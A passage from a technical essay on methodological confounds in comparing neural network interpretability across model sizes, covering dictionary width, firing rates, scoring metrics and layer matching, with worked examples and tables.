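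Finding a unit for a concept can also explain less in a larger model. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled a single neuron that responded to French, prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. A count of concepts with a matching unit would include French for both models, although the neuron seems to account for much less of how the larger model handles French. I think the obvious remedy is to report the effect of disabling each unit alongside the number of concepts found.

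### How wide should the dictionary be?

Researchers commonly either give every model a dictionary of the same width, as in the study that used 16,384 features for three sizes of Gemma 3, or set the dictionary width to a fixed multiple of the residual stream's width, as Heap and colleagues did for Pythia.

Using the same dictionary size for both models can bias the comparison. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 32 features per dimension of Pythia-70M's residual stream, but only 4 per dimension of Pythia-6.9B's. If the larger model represents more features, its dictionary has to leave more of them out or merge them. Merging would make the dictionary's units broader and harder to explain. Leaving out rare features could make the average unit easier to explain, because the common features remain, but it would also lower coverage.

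Scaling the dictionary's width with model size avoids that imbalance but requires an assumption about how quickly the number of features grows. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, the residual stream becomes 8 times as wide, while the total number of neurons grows about 43-fold and the number of parameters about 100-fold. The usual rule scales the dictionary in proportion to the residual stream's width, so the larger model gets 8 times as many dictionary features per layer. There's no strong evidence that this is the right factor.

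Width affects scores because of feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In a narrow dictionary, a single feature might fire on the names of court cases. A wider dictionary trained on the same activations might have one feature for criminal cases, another for civil cases and a third for the "v." between the parties. Narrower features are often easier to describe exactly, but splitting can also leave gaps. Arora and colleagues list splitting as a drawback of learned features, along with absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the inputs that a broader one should fire on. If the broad feature fires on the names of all court cases except Supreme Court cases, predictions based on the description "names of court cases" will be wrong for those exceptions.

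A difference in dictionary size can look like an effect of model size. Suppose a researcher trains two dictionaries on the same model. In the narrow one, 60% of 2,000 features pass an interpretability test, which is 1,200. In the wide one, 70% of 8,000 pass, which is 5,600. Both the pass rate and the count are higher, even though the model is the same. If the researcher had used the narrow dictionary for a small model and the wide one for a large model, the whole difference would have looked like a benefit of model size.

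Splitting also occurs when the network itself grows. The separate neurons for different kinds of car in Cammarata's larger image models come from training a larger network, so any change they cause in the scores is a real effect of size. With only one dictionary width per model, it's hard to tell which kind of splitting has happened. Training dictionaries of several widths for each model would help a lot, because a researcher could then compare the models at equal width, at an equal multiple of the residual stream's width, and at whatever widths reconstruct the activations equally well. A trend that holds in all three comparisons is unlikely to come from the choice of width.

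### Two vision transformers

Colin and colleagues compared ViT-S and ViT-B, two image classifiers of the same general design. ViT-B's layers are twice as wide. They gave each model a dictionary with ten features per dimension, which came to 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for ViT-B.

People saw examples of what activated a feature, then did one of two tasks. In the first, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to fire. This gives a localizability score, where 50 corresponds to the feature's average strength in the image and 100 to its strongest point. The median score was 80.3 for ViT-S and 86 for ViT-B. In the second task, people described the feature in words, and a separate model measured how well the description matched the images that activated the feature most. This score, called plausibility, was 0.274 for ViT-S and 0.273 for ViT-B, compared with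 about 0.19 for mismatched descriptions. So people were better at pointing to the larger model's features but no better at describing them, at least by this measure, though they agreed with each other slightly more about the larger model's features (0.519 against 0.493).

Several explanations for the gap in localizability look unlikely. The two dictionaries reconstructed the activations equally well, accounting for about 71.5% of the variance in both models, though this leaves more than a quarter of each model's variance outside the dictionary. ViT-B's dictionary was more stable, with 80.4% of its features reappearing in a second dictionary compared with 64.6% for ViT-S. But the localizability gap remained among the stable features alone, at 80.2 against 86.4. It narrowed to 69.2 against 73.8 when the researchers used a different method to find where each feature fires.

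Dictionary width is harder to rule out. Both dictionaries allow 38 active features at a time, but ViT-B's has twice as many features, so its average feature fires about half as often. That feature might also fire on a smaller part of the image, which would make it easier to point to. Across the six models in the study, those with more concentrated features did have higher localizability. Training a ViT-B dictionary with 3,840 features would be a simple way to test whether width matters.

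The researchers took the three most important features for each of 559 images, then removed repeats, since some features mattered for several images. This left 1,012 features for ViT-S and 1,305 for ViT-B. Someone who wanted to understand how the models classify those images would have 29% more features to explain in ViT-B, although the average feature might be a bit easier to explain. Some of that 29% could again be due to splitting.

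### Neurons or dictionary features?

The choice between neurons and dictionary features can change which model looks more interpretable. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested both with human participants and found that testing only neurons can hide differences between image models, because superposition affects some models more than others. For example, one model might have clearer features than another but pack more of them into each neuron, so that the average neuron is equally confusing in both.

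*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that neurons gave a less complete and less interpretable account of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than principal components did (the directions along which the network's activations vary most). AlexNet is a single, old network, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result for current models.

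Recent work on language models is more favorable to neurons. Arora and colleagues found that some earlier comparisons had used a layer's outputs instead of its neurons' activations. The outputs mix all the activations together and have no special coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest set of components that could account for subject-verb agreement was about 100 times smaller with activations than with outputs. With a better method for ranking components, about 200 neurons were enough, which is similar to the number of dictionary features required. This is evidence that neurons are an efficient way to break up the computation, but it doesn't show that people can describe those 200 neurons.

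The number of units also depends on whether "neuron" means an activation or an output. A layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048 activations but only 512 outputs, so two papers that both report on its "neurons" could differ fourfold in how many they count.

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation of a neuron should cover. Most scores concern the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, look instead at what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John", since the software is called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and the automatic description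 of those inputs doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when each sign counts separately. This estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on how closely related two things must be to count as one. Cammarata puts the figure nearer 97% for strong activations alone, though from small samples and by the slightly different standard that a neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture. Differences of this size between standards could easily hide a trend with model size, so a comparison needs to apply the same standard to every model.

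Neurons can be compared without picking a dictionary width or training a second network for each model, but they aren't the right choice for every comparison. Dictionary features might better separate what a model represents from how it distributes those things across neurons. If a study scores both and finds that neuron scores fall with model size while dictionary scores stay level across a range of widths, that would suggest that the larger model's features are no harder to understand but line up less well with its neurons.

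### Counting positive and negative activations separately

The John neuron is also unusual in that it acts through negative activations. A ReLU neuron can't do this, because its activation is never below zero. Many newer language models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

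Some researchers therefore treat each sign as a separate unit, which doubles the number of units. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, and Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* tests each in both directions, for a total of 884,736 cases.

Counting each sign of a neuron as a separate unit can also change the pass rate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 neurons have one clear meaning when positive and an unrelated clear meaning when negative, and the other 500 have no clear meaning in either direction. None of the neurons pass if each must have a single meaning, but 1,000 of the 2,000 signed units pass. The ratio of features to units also halves, so a model with two features per neuron has only one per signed unit and might not need superposition.

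Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units may not distort comparisons much within a model family, because it doubles the number of units at every size. The pass rate could still shift if larger models make more use of negative activations. Comparisons between families are riskier. Pythia's neurons use GELU, an activation function whose negative outputs are all very small, so most of them have little on the negative side to explain. Counting both signs in Qwen3 but only the positive sign in Pythia would double Qwen3's number of units because of its activation function, regardless of model size.

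## Can a difference in firing rate look like a difference in interpretability?

A unit's firing rate is the share of tokens or images on which it is active. If units fire less often in a large model than in a small one, several common scores will fall even when the explanations make errors at the same rate, and other scores can rise even when the explanations are just as vague. The firing rate also affects which examples an explainer sees and whether a unit gets a score at all.

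### Equal error rates, unequal scores

Suppose an explanation predicts, token by token, whether a unit fires. It correctly predicts 90% of firings and wrongly predicts a firing on 1% of the tokens where the unit is silent. In 100,000 tokens, a unit with a firing rate of 5% fires 5,000 times. The explanation predicts 4,500 of these firings and gives 950 false alarms, so its precision (the share of predicted firings that are real) is 4,500/5,450, or 0.83. A unit with a firing rate of 0.5% fires only 500 times. At the same error rates, the explanation predicts 450 of these firings and gives 995 false alarms on the 99,500 silent tokens, so its precision falls to 0.31.

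To put this in general terms, let f be the firing rate, h the share of firings caught and a the false alarm rate. The explanation predicts a firing on a share q of all tokens:

q = hf + a(1 − f).

The scores are then

precision = hf / q,

correlation = (h − a) √[f(1 − f) / (q(1 − q))],

balanced accuracy = (h + 1 − a) / 2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firings caught and the share of silent tokens correctly predicted to be silent, so its formula does not include f. The table also gives F1, which combines precision with the share of firings caught.

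| Firing rate | Precision | F1 | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.945 |
| 0.5% | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.945 |
| 0.05% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.945 |

If a small model's units fire on 5% of tokens and a large model's fire on 0.5%, a researcher who measures interpretability with correlation will report that it falls steeply with size, while one who uses balanced accuracy will report no change.

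Balanced accuracy is stable only for this kind of error. Suppose instead that every explanation is too broad by the same factor, so that it catches every firing but predicts twice as many as occur, as "legal language" might for a unit that fires on court cases. Precision is then 0.5 and F1 is 0.67 at any firing rate, and correlation stays near 0.7. Balanced accuracy, however, rises from 0.974 at a firing rate of 5% to 0.9975 at 0.5%, so the rarer unit looks better explained even though half the predicted firings are wrong for both units.

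The firing rate affects how each of these scores treats at least one of the two kinds of error. Whether two explanations are equally good therefore depends on whether false alarms should be counted relative to the number of silent tokens or the number of firings.

### Metrics that miss broad explanations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for this problem. They took the correct labels for a unit's concept, added random false ones until the number of labels doubled, and checked whether the score dropped by more than 0.001. In simulations, almost every metric passed for units that fire on more than 10% of inputs. For rarer units, the drop in metrics such as accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC) shrank towards zero. On real units from vision and language models, balanced accuracy passed for only 54% of units and AUC for 59%, while correlation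 and F1 passed for more than 99%.

A second test removed half of the correct labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. Only five metrics passed both tests: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union of predicted and real firings, and area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend these for judging explanations. But correlation and F1 are the scores that fell in the table above, so a metric that is good for choosing between two explanations of one unit can still mislead in a comparison between models.

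The choice of test passages can change what a metric measures. A detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages in effect measures balanced accuracy, however rarely the unit fires. Simulation tests often mix strongly activating fragments with random ones, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Suppose a unit with a firing rate of 0.5% fires on 10% of tokens in the strongly activating fragments, and these make up half the test. It then fires on about 5% of all test tokens, and the correlation in the worked example goes back up from 0.53 to about 0.86.

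Mixed sampling hides the effect of rarity, but it also makes it harder to detect when an explanation is too broad. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels, correlation with mixed sampling dropped noticeably for only 60% of units. They think this explains why some explanations that scored very high under OpenAI's method had fairly low F1 scores when other researchers tested them.

Detection is further complicated because it works on passages rather than tokens. If firings were spread at random, a unit that fires on 5% of tokens would fire at least once in 96% of 64-token passages, while a unit that fires on 0.5% of tokens would do so in 27%. The inactive half of the test would then come from an unusual 4% of passages for the first unit and from most ordinary text for the second.

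### The strongest examples in a fixed amount of text

Researchers usually search the same amount of text for every unit and show the explainer the strongest examples, so the examples for a unit that fires often are a much more extreme sample of its firings. In 10 million tokens, a unit active on 1% of tokens fires 100,000 times, and its top 20 examples are the strongest 0.02% of its firings. A unit active on 0.01% of tokens fires 1,000 times, and its top 20 are the strongest 2%.

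Suppose both units respond to names of court cases, and Supreme Court cases make up the strongest 1% of their firings. All 20 examples for the common unit will be Supreme Court cases, and the explainer will probably say the unit responds to those. For the rarer unit, ten of the 20 examples will be other cases, which should lead to a more accurate explanation. The direction of the resulting bias depends on the test, because the narrow explanation does well when the test also uses the strongest firings and badly when it covers the whole range.

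A difference in firing rate can also look like a difference in interpretability when the examples are images. Zimmermann and colleagues drew both the example images and the strongly activating test images from the 200 that activated each unit most. In a set of a million images, those 200 are the top 0.04% of activating images for a unit active on half of the set, but the top 20% for a unit active on one image in a thousand.

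One remedy is to also show the explainer weaker firings. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations, then tested the explanation on separate articles. Each set of articles had about 500,000 tokens, so a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens would fire only about 50 times per set. If units fire less often in larger models, the same amount of text will yield fewer examples per unit.

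### Do units in larger models fire less often?

An early large study suggests that firing rates differ with model size, at least in part of the network. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined Meta's OPT family, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron fires when its activation is above zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a varied collection of over 20 million tokens. Larger models generally had more of these dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often.

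This pattern was confined to the first half of the network, and the second half had hardly any dead neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent a limited number of simple patterns, such as particular words, so a large model has enough neurons for some to be dedicated to each pattern. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 neurons that fired almost exclusively on a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word such as "title", "titles" and "Title". These neurons should be very easy to explain, so rarer firing can come with a real gain in interpretability.

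The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. Unlike the rest of the family, it applies a rescaling step called layer normalisation after each block instead of before it. An architectural detail can therefore affect the number of dead neurons more than a large change in size does.

A more controlled study found almost no effect of size. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and similar ratios of width to depth. One set used ReLU and another used SiLU, a smoother function that rarely outputs exactly zero. They counted a neuron as inactive on a token if its contribution was small, and set the cutoff so that skipping all such neurons raised perplexity by 1%.

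From these measurements they estimated the share of active neurons that each model would reach with unlimited training data. From the smallest model to the largest, this share rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 points with SiLU. The distribution of firing rates across individual neurons was also similar at every size, except in some layers.

Other factors affected firing more consistently. ReLU models always had fewer active neurons than SiLU models of the same size. More training data made ReLU models sparser and SiLU models less sparse. Deeper, narrower models were sparser, up to a point. Smaller models also approached their limiting sparsity faster. If all models in a family train on the same amount of text, the larger ones may be further from their limits, so a difference in firing rate may partly reflect unfinished training.

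The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because OPT covers a much wider range of sizes and the studies define firing differently. In one ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues counted 61% fewer active neurons with their cutoff than with a cutoff of zero.

Most current language models have no natural zero to use as a cutoff. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how many of the smallest activations could be set to zero while keeping 99% of a model's accuracy. Larger Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models generally tolerated more zeros, which fits inneratom-ai's finding that the share of neurons a model needs falls with size.

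However, size alone didn't determine tolerance, which also varied by task. The larger Gemma 3 models tolerated more zeros after instruction tuning, which left their architecture unchanged. Tolerance also differs from firing rate, since a neuron can be active on many tokens while contributing little to the answer. For these models, a firing rate depends on the researcher's choice of threshold. If each neuron counts as firing on its strongest 1% of tokens, all neurons have the same rate by definition. With one fixed threshold for every model, the rates also depend on how large each model's activations tend to be.

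Researchers may unintentionally set the average firing rate of dictionary features. Many sparse autoencoders allow a fixed number of active features per token. The dictionaries in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* allow 64, and have 2,048 features for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Pythia-6.9B. The average feature therefore fires on about 3.1% of tokens in the small model and 0.39% in the large one. With the same 90% of firings caught and 1% false alarms, correlation would fall from 0.81 to 0.48 purely because of the dictionary settings.

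### Units that never fire

A dead neuron has no correlation score, because its activation never varies. The researcher can leave it out or count it as zero, and this choice can create a trend. Suppose live neurons score 0.4 on average in both a small and a large model, but 10% of neurons are dead in the small one and 70% in the large one. Both models average 0.4 without the dead neurons, but if those count as zero, the small model averages 0.36 and the large one 0.12.

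Whether a unit looks dead also depends on how much text it is tested on. A neuron that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has about an 18% chance of firing in a sample of 20 million. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. These neurons might be interpretable, but no one can tell from that data.

Widening a network can produce dead units if only a few units are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, which limits the number of active neurons in each layer, 3.5% of neurons were dead at 32 times the base width with eight active at a time. At 64 times the base width, 22.9% were dead, even though the researchers reset rarely active neurons during training.

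### A few huge activations

Language models often produce enormous values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates at a few tokens, commonly the first token of a text. In the middle layers of the ten models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, these values were so large that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream.

A sparse autoencoder also has to reconstruct this direction. In three of the models, it used about 63 of its 64 active features to do so on tokens with massive activations. These features made up only about 1% of a dictionary, but in the most affected models they filled the top of the importance ranking. A feature's importance is how much the model's predictions worsen when the feature is set to zero.

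The researchers then trained new dictionaries with the dominant direction removed from the input, and added that direction back to the output. One language model wrote explanations of the 100 most important features and 100 random ones, and another tested each explanation on passages that activated the feature and random passages that didn't. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

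| Model | Important features, before | Important features, after | Random features, before | Random features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.732 | 0.773 | 0.755 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.799 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.722 | 0.789 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.742 | 0.819 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.806 |
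| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 | 0.768 | 0.833 | 0.801 |

Scores for important features rose sharply in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, fell in Llama and hardly changed in the larger Gemma model. They fell slightly in Gemma-2-2B, where the 95% interval only just excludes zero. Scores for random features changed by about 0.03 at most, so massive activations matter mainly to studies that choose features by importance.

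Differences in firing rate could create an apparent effect of size in a comparison of networks of different sizes. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.28 higher than Pythia-1.4B on important features before the correction, but the gap was 0.01 afterwards. With the roles of the explainer and scorer language models swapped, Llama's lead of 0.16 became a deficit of 0.01.

Llama's high initial score may come from features that are very easy to recognise. Its massive activations are concentrated at the first token, and the features that reconstruct them fire almost exclusively there. A scorer can easily recognise the start of a text because no words come before it.

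Very large activations can also distort the examples in a simulation test. Suppose a feature reaches 1,000 on the first token of a text and about 10 on the words it otherwise responds to. If the researcher rescales its activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, the first token becomes 10 and everything else rounds to zero. In the examples given to the explainer, the feature would appear to respond only to the beginning of a text.

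The dominant direction also distorts checks on the dictionary's quality. The Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Two dictionaries can therefore account for nearly the same share of total variance while one captures much less of what the model represents.

### Width and sparsity separately

If wider networks are also sparser, comparing networks of different sizes can't show whether width or sparsity affects interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* varies the two independently. It trains 35 small language models on children's stories, one for each combination of seven widths and five settings for how many neurons may be active in each layer, including no limit. All use the same data in the same order and the same random seed.

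They scored four of these models for interpretability. At 32 times the base width, limiting the number of active neurons raised the score from 0.667 to 0.866, about twice the gain from widening an ordinary (dense) model 32-fold. The 95% intervals of dense models with adjacent widths overlap, so the gain from each increase in width is uncertain. The sparse model's interval, from 0.82 to 0.91, lies well above those of all the dense models.

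In the sparse model, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at once, which gives an average firing rate of about 0.1%. Because the test uses equal numbers of active and silent passages, this low rate can't change the score through precision. It could still make the test easier. When a neuron fires this rarely, random silent passages will seldom resemble the active ones, so a broad explanation will often be enough to tell them apart.

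Other evidence suggests that the sparse neurons really are clearer. The researchers inspected 20 random sparse neurons by hand and found that each responded to a specific concept, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. They also trained a narrower dense layer to reproduce the output of a sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons.

### Why image units showed no such link

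Zimmermann and colleagues expected rarely active units to be easier to understand, since they might respond to one particular feature of an image. For each unit, they measured the share of positions in its response map with no positive activation, and the share of images for which the whole map had none. Neither measure was meaningfully related to people's scores.

This can be true even if forcing a network to be sparse makes its units clearer. Neurons in the sparse language model had to compete for eight places during training, which changes what they learn. The image study compared units that happened to be more or less sparse in networks without that limit. A unit in such a network could respond to several unrelated things and still fire rarely, if each of those things is rare. *Sparse Transformer* describes a similar problem with an earlier, softer method of making neurons less active,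 which could mask polysemantic neurons instead of removing them.

The image test also uses only the images that produce the strongest and weakest responses. A unit that fires on half of all images might respond most strongly to dogs and moderately to many unrelated things. Those unrelated things would never appear in the test, so the unit could score as well as one that fires only on dogs.

Measurement noise may also have hidden a weak relation. With 30 answers per unit, the researchers accepted an uncertainty of about 0.1 in each unit's score, and they tested only about 84 units per model.

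### Less extreme images

To see how much their test of extremes left out, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on the ImageNet-trained and web-trained versions of ResNet-50. Participants saw the same kind of example images as before, but the two new images came from less extreme parts of the unit's range. The strong image came from the 99th percentile of activations in the medium version, the 95th in the hard version and the 85th in the very hard version. The weak images also became less extreme.

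Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile and fell further in the harder versions. With synthetic images as the examples, people were already close to chance in the medium version. A unit's original score was only weakly related to how much that score dropped, so units that were easy at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy.

A unit could respond to one thing at its strongest and something else at lower levels, which would make the examples irrelevant to the new images. The researchers checked 15 units in GoogLeNet and found that each unit's activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses. This makes the possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars could also have a single peak if the two ranges overlap.

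The harder tests compared two versions of the same network design, so they don't measure the effect of size. The finding that larger image models are no easier to understand comes only from tests with extreme images. Two models could both score 0.8 on those images, while at the 99th percentile one drops to 0.7 and the other to 0.55.

Harder tests of this kind can also reintroduce the firing-rate confound, because the percentiles cover all images, including those on which the unit is silent. For a unit active on half of the images, the 99th percentile marks the top 2% of its firings. For a unit active on 0.5% of images, the 99th percentile is an image on which it doesn't fire, so participants would have to choose between two images that don't activate it. Many dictionary features fire this rarely. Taking percentiles only over the images on which the unit fires, in the way that Paulo and colleagues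 sampled from weak to strong activations, avoids the problem.

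## Which layers should be compared?

In OPT, dead neurons became more common with size only in the first half of the network, so a comparison of only later layers would have shown hardly any change. The choice of layers can also affect interpretability scores, and choosing is harder when the models differ in depth. Layer 6 (counting from 0) is halfway through a 12-layer model but only an eighth of the way through a 48-layer model.

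Layer 6 of a 12-layer model and layer 6 of a 48-layer model may do different work. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, list four stages that Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark proposed for language models. Roughly, the earliest layers join word-pieces into words, the next ones build features of the text, later ones gather support for particular next tokens, and the last ones sharpen the final prediction. If both models go through all four stages, layer 6 of the 12-layer model might already be gathering support for next tokens while layer 6 of the 48-layer model is still building features. A unit that fires on the names of court cases is probably easier to describe than one that makes "v." a likelier next token, so the two layers could score differently because they belong to different stages.

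### Three ways to match layers

Matching by absolute position pairs layer 6 of one model with layer 6 of the other, which assumes that what a layer does depends only on how many layers come before it. Matching by relative depth (a layer's position divided by the number of layers) pairs layer 6 of 12 with layer 24 of 48, which assumes that a deeper model spreads the same sequence of work evenly over more layers. Matching by function ignores position and pairs layers whose activations are most alike, or from which the model's output can be predicted equally well. This assumes that the chosen measure captures whatever matters for interpretability.

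Matching layers by relative depth is the general rule with the best evidence. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, for every text and layer, found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. Two layers count as similar if texts tend to have the same neighbours in both. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths were more alike on average than other layers.

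Csordás and colleagues reached a similar result by another method. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5-14B and measured how well the small model's activations predicted the large one's. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model does much the same computation in smaller steps.

Relative depth is only a loose guide to which layers correspond, however. The Llama and Gemma layers that agreed on seven neighbours have relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48. Relative depth is also less reliable when the models differ greatly in depth. Between Mistral-7B, with 32 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, with 80, the early layers matched almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size have to parse their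 input, but the more abstract work in the middle layers can be compressed. Matching by relative depth would pair layer 10 of Mistral-7B with layer 25 of Llama-3.1-70B, whereas a one-to-one match would pair it with roughly layer 10. Absolute position may therefore be the better rule for early layers.

Matching layers by function could follow these bends, but measures of similarity can disagree. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared dictionary features from Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M with two standard measures. For some layers, one measure was moderately high while the other was very low. Similarity also depends on the text used. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar activations at every depth on web text, but their later layers diverged on prompts that contained instructions. The later layers of Llama-3.1-70B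 and Mistral-7B all resembled one another, so a late layer in one model had many plausible matches in the other.

The other kind of functional matching uses the logit lens, a technique that applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, Csordás and colleagues found that these early predictions began to converge on the final ones about halfway through the network. A researcher could compare the layer in each model where, say, half of the five most likely tokens match the final five. This works badly if an early layer represents the answer in a form that the output step can't decode. The matching point could also change with the difficulty of the text, and the Llama result comes from only ten maths problems.

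Even matching layers perfectly by function could hide part of the effect of size. If a larger model does something new in its middle layers, those layers have no counterpart in the smaller model and are left out of the comparison, although they might be the hardest to explain. These studies also mostly compare the residual stream, which can be similar at two layers whose neurons have different functions.

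### How the matching rule can create a trend

Suppose scores fall by 0.01 with each layer, so that layer l scores 0.5 − 0.01l in any model. The 12-layer model (layers 0 to 11) then averages 0.445, while the 48-layer model (layers 0 to 47) averages 0.265, even though the larger model's first 12 layers score the same as the smaller model's.

Suppose that scores depend only on relative depth d, as 0.5 − 0.2d. Layer 6 has a relative depth of 0.5 in the small model and 0.125 in the large one, so its scores are 0.40 and 0.475. A researcher who compared layer 6 in both would conclude that the larger model is easier to interpret, but the difference comes entirely from matching layers by number.

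| Comparison | If scores depend on absolute layer: small, large | If scores depend on relative depth: small, large |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 in both | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.40, 0.475 |
| Layer 6 of 12 with layer 24 of 48 | 0.44, 0.26 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Average of all layers | 0.445, 0.265 | 0.408, 0.402 |

The fall from 0.445 to 0.265 is a real effect of size if the question is how hard the whole network is to explain. The larger model has 36 additional layers with units that are hard to explain, which lowers the average score, so depth mediates the effect of size. But in this example, making the model larger does not make its existing layers harder to understand.

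### Does depth explain OpenAI's result?

OpenAI suggested that later layers are harder to explain. This would account for the lower average scores of larger models if "later" means more layers away from the input. If it means a larger fraction of the way through the model, adding layers should hardly change the average, as the bottom row of the table shows. The evidence that deeper models spread the same sequence of computations over more layers therefore counts somewhat against the suggestion, though not decisively, because layers with similar activations may not have equally explainable neurons.

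Atkinson and Feucht describe a decline in interpretability in the later layers of BERT, an older language model, similar to the decline in GPT-2 XL. Their features came from an early form of dictionary learning. But we can't tell from a decline within one model whether absolute or relative depth matters. The decline in GPT-2 XL may not be steady either. Neurons in layer 10 of its 48 layers have an average score of 0.147, close to the whole model's average of 0.15. If scores fell in a straight line, a layer that early would be well above average.

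Testing whether the extra layers in larger models explain their lower scores would require scores for each layer in models of several sizes. OpenAI has released scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which is enough to plot score against layer for one size. If the curves for different sizes coincide when plotted against absolute layer, the extra layers explain the lower scores. If the curves have the same shape when plotted against relative depth but are lower throughout for larger models, something besides depth is responsible.

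Comparing models with the same number of layers would be a more direct test. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, and Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32. If neuron scores fell from the smaller to the larger model in each pair, extra layers couldn't be the reason. Pythia-1B would be useful too, since it has more parameters than Pythia-410M but only 16 layers.

### Scores by layer in Pythia and in image models

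Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores for dictionary features got worse in later layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but saw no overall decline in Pythia-1B. Comparing only the first layers of these models could therefore show a different effect of size than comparing only the last layers.

One possible reason for the decline is that later features are more abstract. Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, the activity of deeper features was spread more widely over different tokens. But scores also fell with depth in the small models with random weights, where this spread didn't increase, so abstraction can't be the whole explanation.

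Poorly trained dictionaries can also produce a decline. When the researchers trained dictionaries for Pythia-1B on only 1 million tokens, scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and then fell sharply with depth. More training data didn't remove the decline in the smaller Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, where dictionaries trained on a billion tokens gave similar results. Still, if a researcher trained every model's dictionaries on the same number of tokens and the larger model's needed more, its later layers could score badly for that reason alone.

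The choice of layers in this study probably matters less than it first appears, because the average relative depths are similar. The study used every layer of the 6-layer Pythia-70M and every fourth layer of the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B. Assuming the sampling started at layer 0 in both models, the average relative depth is 0.42 in Pythia-70M and 0.44 in Pythia-6.9B, although the average layer number is 2.5 in the smaller model and 14 in the larger one.

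In image models, interpretability does not generally decline with depth. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged people's scores within each layer of their nine models, then calculated the rank correlation between these averages and relative depth. Most models had no substantial correlation. The exceptions were the CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which were trained on web data. Both had strong correlations, with later layers easier to interpret. The ImageNet-trained versions had much smaller correlations.

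The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets might make later layers clearer at the expense of early ones, though the CLIP models' different training task could also be the cause. Either way, two models can have the same average score while one has clearer early layers and the other clearer late ones. A comparison at a single depth could favour either model, depending on the depth chosen.

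These correlations are rough because the study tested only a few units in each layer. Relative depth is also hard to define in GoogLeNet, where several layers run in parallel.

### Two sizes of Gemma 2

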